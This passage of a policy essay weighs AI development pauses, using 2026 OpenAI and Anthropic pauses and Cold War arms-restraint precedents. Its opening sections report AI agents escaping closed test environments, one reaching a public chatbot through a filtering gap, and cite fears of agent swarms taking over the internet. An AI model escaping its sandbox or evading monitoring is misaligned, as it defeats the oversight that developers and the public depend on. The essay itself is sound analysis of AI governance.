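| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | First training stage of its next generation | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | Use of a new model to help build its successors | 14 days for each model |

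The August pause, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, did not stop OpenAI from releasing products, and the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had by then talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. No joint pause followed, and OpenAI paused alone again nine days later.

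*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, describes the incident behind the second pause. On 20 September an AI agent found a gap in the filtering of its closed test environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company paused internal work on its latest models, while ChatGPT and its developer service kept running. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more safety measures.

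That pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had announced it only on 25 September, so rivals had less than a week to join. OpenAI separately held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Holding back a release protects customers, but a company can still use the model internally.

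OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Even if all its frontier work had stopped for that whole time, the pauses would have used up a little over a quarter of a three-month lead.

Anthropic's first response to its own incidents was also partial. Its models had escaped test environments three times in more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to 北京商报. The company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. No particular incident prompted the November delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

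Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would slow down. A week later, apparently no rival had matched the delay or the 14-day wait, though a week was very little time to respond.

Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators in September, and OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing its first phase with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Amodei hopes competition can improve safety in this way. He writes in his November essay that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. So far this has worked for a measure that slows companies only a little, but not for pauses. Companies that lose recruits over a safety practice would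 not necessarily copy one that also put them behind their rivals.

### Carrying on at less than full speed

None of these companies has settled on a long pause, but developers that don't pause can still follow very different policies. A developer can train and release models as fast as its chips allow. It can train at full speed but delay releases, or wait before using each model in its own research. It can also accept a capability limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

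Lifland's group has estimated what some of these measures would do. The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build others | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume that developers apply the wait to every improvement. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that they begin in January 2027. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new model.

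In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues during the delay, so it can still improve its existing models and prepare a better training run. How much a pause slows progress therefore depends more on which work stops than on how long the pause lasts.

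These delays also set back whoever adopts them alone. Suppose only American developers observed the 60- to 90-day wait and China kept its speed. By the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work, the wait would have delayed America by 3.5 to 5 months, which is longer than Raschka's three-month lead. A law that only slowed American companies could put China ahead, just as a pause would, unless something also slowed China.

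### Amodei's route to a slowdown

Amodei's plan tries to deal with this problem. His September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

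He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Each company would admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. He thought this could allow time for safety work without giving up America's lead.

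The November essay expands the second step into a five-part outline for American legislation. Developers would assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and again before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, would stop developers from using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

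Lifland supports most of this but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models when they cross capability thresholds without matching safety work. He also infers from the essay that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work will make AI turn out well. The choice of fallback depends on how much careful work is needed. If a year is enough, a paced lead might provide it, but if safety needs many years, any lead America has now would be too short.

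According to Reuters, by December Amodei was describing national rules, export controls and China's own caution as a more realistic route to a global slowdown than a joint pause. This route has the advantage that nobody has to accept an offer, so an actor refused a joint pause can start on its part immediately. Congress can regulate American companies, Washington can restrict chip exports, and Beijing can restrain its own developers for its own reasons.

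But it still needs several things to go right, and Amodei controls none of them. In September, Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) pointed out that the industry had no agreed standard for paced development. They also thought Trump was uninterested and Congress was unlikely to act in time. Leicht added that if even one major developer refused to slow, almost as much risk would remain.

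China's caution is the least certain part. Beijing dismissed the September essay as fear-mongering, but Singer thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That could happen without any American concession, but it might happen late, since a developer three months behind the leader sees each new danger later.

### Whether pacing is a race under another name

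Critics can object that this is still a race. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead, would deny China chips to keep them there, and says in the September essay that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position would also suit his company, Anthropic. Karpf notes that it was winning the race when Amodei wrote the essay, had just had two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares by pointing to a potential market of $30 trillion.

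The objection is right in the ordinary sense of "race", because a leader that goes as slowly as it can without losing is still basing its speed on its rivals' speed. Lifland's fallback is also a race in this sense, even though he wants a pause and Amodei does not.

A slower race can still be safer than a fast one. Suppose export controls lengthened America's lead from three months to nine. American developers could delay the frontier by six months to work on safety and still be three months ahead, even if China moved as fast as the controls allowed. If they didn't slow down, the controls would only make their victory more secure.

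Amodei could answer the objection by committing in advance to how much of any extra lead Anthropic would use in this way, and the November legislation could require the same of every American developer. One method would be waiting periods that grow with the lead. Outside evaluators could check whether companies observed them, which would give China some evidence that the chip controls were providing time for safety as well as an advantage over China, though it would probably still object to the controls.

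## Earlier requests for joint restraint and what followed

Governments have faced these choices before, over weapons. Five cases from the Cold War each took a different path through the decision:

| Years | What the restraint covered | What happened | Proposer's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1950 | Hydrogen bomb | Advisers suggested a request, but the president never made it | Rely on existing atomic bombs |
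| 1958–1961 | Nuclear tests | Both sides stopped without a treaty, and one later resumed | Resume testing |
| 1969–1972 | Biological weapons | One side stopped alone, a treaty followed, and the other side cheated | Stop anyway |
| 1985–1987 | Nuclear tests | One side stopped alone and asked the other to join, which refused | Wait a while, then resume |
| 1991 | Short-range nuclear weapons | One side acted alone and the other followed within days | Go ahead anyway |

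### The hydrogen bomb, 1949

In the autumn of 1949, soon after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it but split over what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer and five other members wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to call it wrong on ethical grounds and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. According to the committee's report, they thought the US commitment should depend on the Soviet response.

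Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work without inspectors. According to the committee, only a full test would show whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi expected American instruments to detect a foreign test. They also thought the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs if another country built a hydrogen bomb anyway. But they did not say whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets refused the pledge. Most calls for an AI pause likewise do not say whether a country should go ahead if others refuse to pause.

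The omission mattered less in 1949, because the atomic stockpile gave the United States time to wait for a reply. The committee expected the weapon to take up to five years even with a concerted effort, and it recommended expanding production of material for ordinary atomic bombs in the meantime. Spending a few months asking Moscow would therefore have done little harm, and by the earlier formula even a small chance that Moscow would accept could have justified asking.

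President Truman never sent the invitation, so nobody can know how Stalin would have answered. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to proceed. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Within six years the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a later history, argues that the committee was basically right, because the United States could safely have risked the Soviet Union going ahead.

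### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and appealed to the others to do the same. President Eisenhower was suspicious, and in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) he pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished an exceptionally intense series of tests, while an American series was about to begin.

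Experts from the two governments then met in Geneva and agreed that a system for detecting tests was technically possible. The day after they finished, Eisenhower made an offer of his own in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* (1958). The United States would stop testing for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union tested. Under a treaty, it could then renew the halt each year if an agreed inspection system was working and the parties were making progress on wider arms control. The offer set a start date and a fixed term for the halt, and a condition that would end it, so it was much more complete than Anthropic's offer of June 2026.

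The Soviet Union broke the condition almost immediately by testing after the talks opened on 31 October. If Eisenhower had applied the condition strictly, the moratorium would have ended within its first two weeks. Instead, he declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would keep refraining from testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped.

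The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to verify the halt in nuclear testing. By the end of 1959 their experts disagreed about whether seismic instruments could detect underground explosions. Eisenhower let the formal moratorium expire on 31 December and promised only to give notice before any new test (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). The halt continued with no end date and no agreed way to end it. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960, but neither superpower resumed testing at once.

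On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and it held more than 40 tests in two months. In a television address the following March, which the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months. He said it had now tested 30 high-yield weapons, 14 of them in the new series, compared with 20 tested by the United States before the moratorium. Khrushchev had warned in 1960 that if one country broke the halt, others would have to follow, but the prospect of American tests did not deter him.

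Kennedy conceded that the Soviet test series had not produced nuclear superiority. He was more worried about the next series, because the United States had been slow to resume testing. He authorised underground tests within days, but American atmospheric tests could not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones. He rejected another halt with the laboratories on standby, because he thought good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place. He said the United States now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

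In January 1963 Kennedy paused testing again, on narrower terms. He postponed underground tests in Nevada while talks were under way, but kept the ability to resume at any time and ruled out another indefinite halt (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Both superpowers kept testing underground, and some explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders, according to declassified documents (National Security Archive, 2013).

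### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1972

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. He supported a British draft treaty and hoped other nations would follow, but he did not make the decision depend on them. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) found no sign that he had discussed the decision with Moscow beforehand.

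Nixon gave up little when he renounced biological weapons. His science advisers considered them slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield, and the United States kept its nuclear and chemical weapons. The decision also eased criticism of its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The promise was therefore easy to keep, but it was also weak evidence of American intentions.

American officials tried to show that they were sincere. They began destroying the biological weapons stocks in July 1971, with wide press coverage, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site. The director of a Soviet institute that studied America later told historians that the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances whatever the United States did. Soviet diplomats were more responsive and dropped their demand for a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. On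 5 August 1971 the two governments released identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention.

The negotiators had removed much of the substance of the British draft, and the treaty they opened for signature in 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

In the decision tree, this is the branch where the responder accepts and cheats. But Nixon had decided to stop before there was a treaty, so the treaty the Soviets broke left the United States no worse armed than it would have been without one. A country that agreed to an AI pause only because its rival had agreed would lose much more from the same deception.

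### Gorbachev's halt, 1985 to 1987

In June 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed a joint halt to nuclear tests in a letter to President Reagan. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop alone from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. Lifland now wants America to do much the same with AI, pausing first and then asking others to join.

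Reagan refused, and the United States held more than 20 tests during the 19 months in which the Soviet Union held none. Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for the refusal. The Soviet Union had mostly completed its latest round of weapons development, while the United States was in the middle of its own. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", which was essentially Eisenhower's complaint of 1958. Moscow announced the halt publicly a day after the private letter, so American officials took it for propaganda. Some also remembered how the last moratorium had ended in 1961 and were determined not to be deceived again.

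Better verification would probably not have changed Reagan's answer. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors to settle questions about cheating if the United States joined the moratorium, according to Time. Reagan decided later that month that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The State Department still said in August 1986 that a moratorium was "not in our security interests" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). This was deadlock, since Reagan preferred continued testing by both sides to a joint halt.

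The clearest account of the halt's disadvantages for the Soviet Union is a secret memo that five senior officials wrote in December 1986, now online as the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). They thought the halt had been very valuable politically, but that continuing it while the United States tested might harm Soviet security. They recommended resuming only after the first American test of 1987, at about the old rate, and offering to stop again whenever the United States did. This fallback was well designed because it limited the loss, left the offer open and made the United States go first. The Soviet Union ended its halt after the United States tested in February 1987.

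Reagan had made a counter-offer, inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. The two governments held six expert meetings on testing from July 1986, and in 1988 they ran a joint verification experiment. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's halt helped bring this about. Relations were improving for other reasons too, so it is uncertain how much the halt contributed.

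### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He would do so whether or not the Soviet Union responded, but he invited it to take similar steps. Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later.

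Bush and Gorbachev both had reasons to want these weapons gone. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Both countries had finished modernising their forces and needed to save money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush had also sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill cannot say whether this advance notice mattered more than the leaders' good relations or the size of the cuts.

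Nobody could check the results because, as Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, the two sides exchanged no data on numbers at the time and agreed no inspections. They also understood "central storage", where some of the weapons were to go, differently. The Americans meant sites far from the missile and aircraft bases, while the Russians meant any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, even one at a naval base. In 2004 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound, though it apparently went on with the reductions.

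Even so, Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. Gorbachev had also proposed a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. The unverified cuts worked because each side would have gained from making many of them even if the other had not, so they are weaker evidence about an AI pause that one side would be tempted to break.

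Gorbachev's reply in October 1991 also included a new one-year halt to nuclear tests, which this time prompted Congress to act. It passed a testing moratorium that Bush signed a year later, and the United States has kept to it since, according to Bidgood and Revill. Reagan had refused the request for 19 months, and it succeeded after the Cold War ended, under a different president and Congress.

### A treaty that needs 44 ratifications

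In 1996 governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China are among those that have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so 30 years later the treaty is still not in force.

Requiring all 44 states to ratify gives each one a veto, which is the problem with any strict participation threshold, but on a much larger scale. Even if each state independently had a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only 41%. The treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

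Restraint has still spread without it. India and Pakistan, both on the list of 44, tested in 1998 and have each kept a unilateral moratorium since, as Rabia Akhtar points out in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study. She thinks such steps may never lead to a negotiated agreement, but are valuable because they buy time and make a rival more predictable. A strict condition therefore need not stop anyone from pausing in the meantime, if each state can tolerate a pause without legal promises from the others.

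### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These five cases were chosen to illustrate different branches, so the three in which the responder took some reciprocal step do not imply that requests succeed 60% of the time. Bidgood and Revill give a similar warning about the three cases they study. A fair count would also include the requests that governments considered and dropped, many of which left little trace.

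Nuclear weapons had almost no commercial value. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee wanted the president to tell the public that the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use. No one could say the same of AI. Stopping tests or scrapping warheads saved governments money, whereas an AI pause would reduce the income of large companies and their investors, who would lobby against it. Governments also ran the weapons programmes themselves and could halt them by order.

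A country could not rely on a new hydrogen bomb without exploding one, and foreign instruments could detect the explosion. An AI training run sends out no comparable signal, so proposals for verifying a pause depend on chip counts and access to data centres. Underground nuclear tests and biological weapons are closer parallels because they were also hard to detect. Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty and banned biological weapons without a way to verify compliance.

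Pausing nuclear tests alone also carried no risk of a decisive loss. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months in the 1980s and still had thousands of working warheads at the end. In 1962, Kennedy judged that more than 40 Soviet tests had not given Moscow superiority. If AI systems soon do most AI research, a rival that kept going for 19 months might be impossible to catch. This difference matters less, and the nuclear cases are more reassuring, if a lead in AI does not bring lasting dominance.

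### What still applies

The lessons about sincerity still apply despite these differences, because they concern how a rival interprets a request, not how a weapon works. American presidents distrusted the Soviet halts of 1958 and 1985 partly because each followed a burst of Soviet tests. A developer that calls for a pause just after completing a major training run will meet the same suspicion. Eisenhower gave less cause for suspicion in October 1958, when he stopped testing before an American series was finished.

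A broken pause can make governments less willing to agree to another, even long afterwards. The Soviet tests of 1961 were still shaping American attitudes 24 years later. The earlier calculation of what a joint pause is worth counted only the immediate loss from cheating, so it overstated the value of a pause with poor verification. The two sides still signed the partial test ban within two years of the breach, but Kennedy would no longer accept an open-ended halt without inspection.

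Kennedy's laboratories were slow to restart. AI companies can probably resume faster, as OpenAI showed after its 11-day pause, because their chips and many of their engineers stay busy with existing products. But after a pause of several years, the researchers who know how to train frontier models may have moved on. A country with a three-month lead could lose it during an eight-month restart, so it would need to keep a team together working on safety research or permitted smaller models.

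A refusal can also help later requests succeed if it comes with a counter-offer. Moscow treated Reagan's 1985 invitation to Nevada as an evasion, but it led to the joint experiment of 1988. If Beijing or Washington turned down an AI pause, it could still propose that inspectors from both countries test their methods at one data centre on each side. The trial would not slow AI development in either country, and the next request could include an inspection method that both governments had already seen working.
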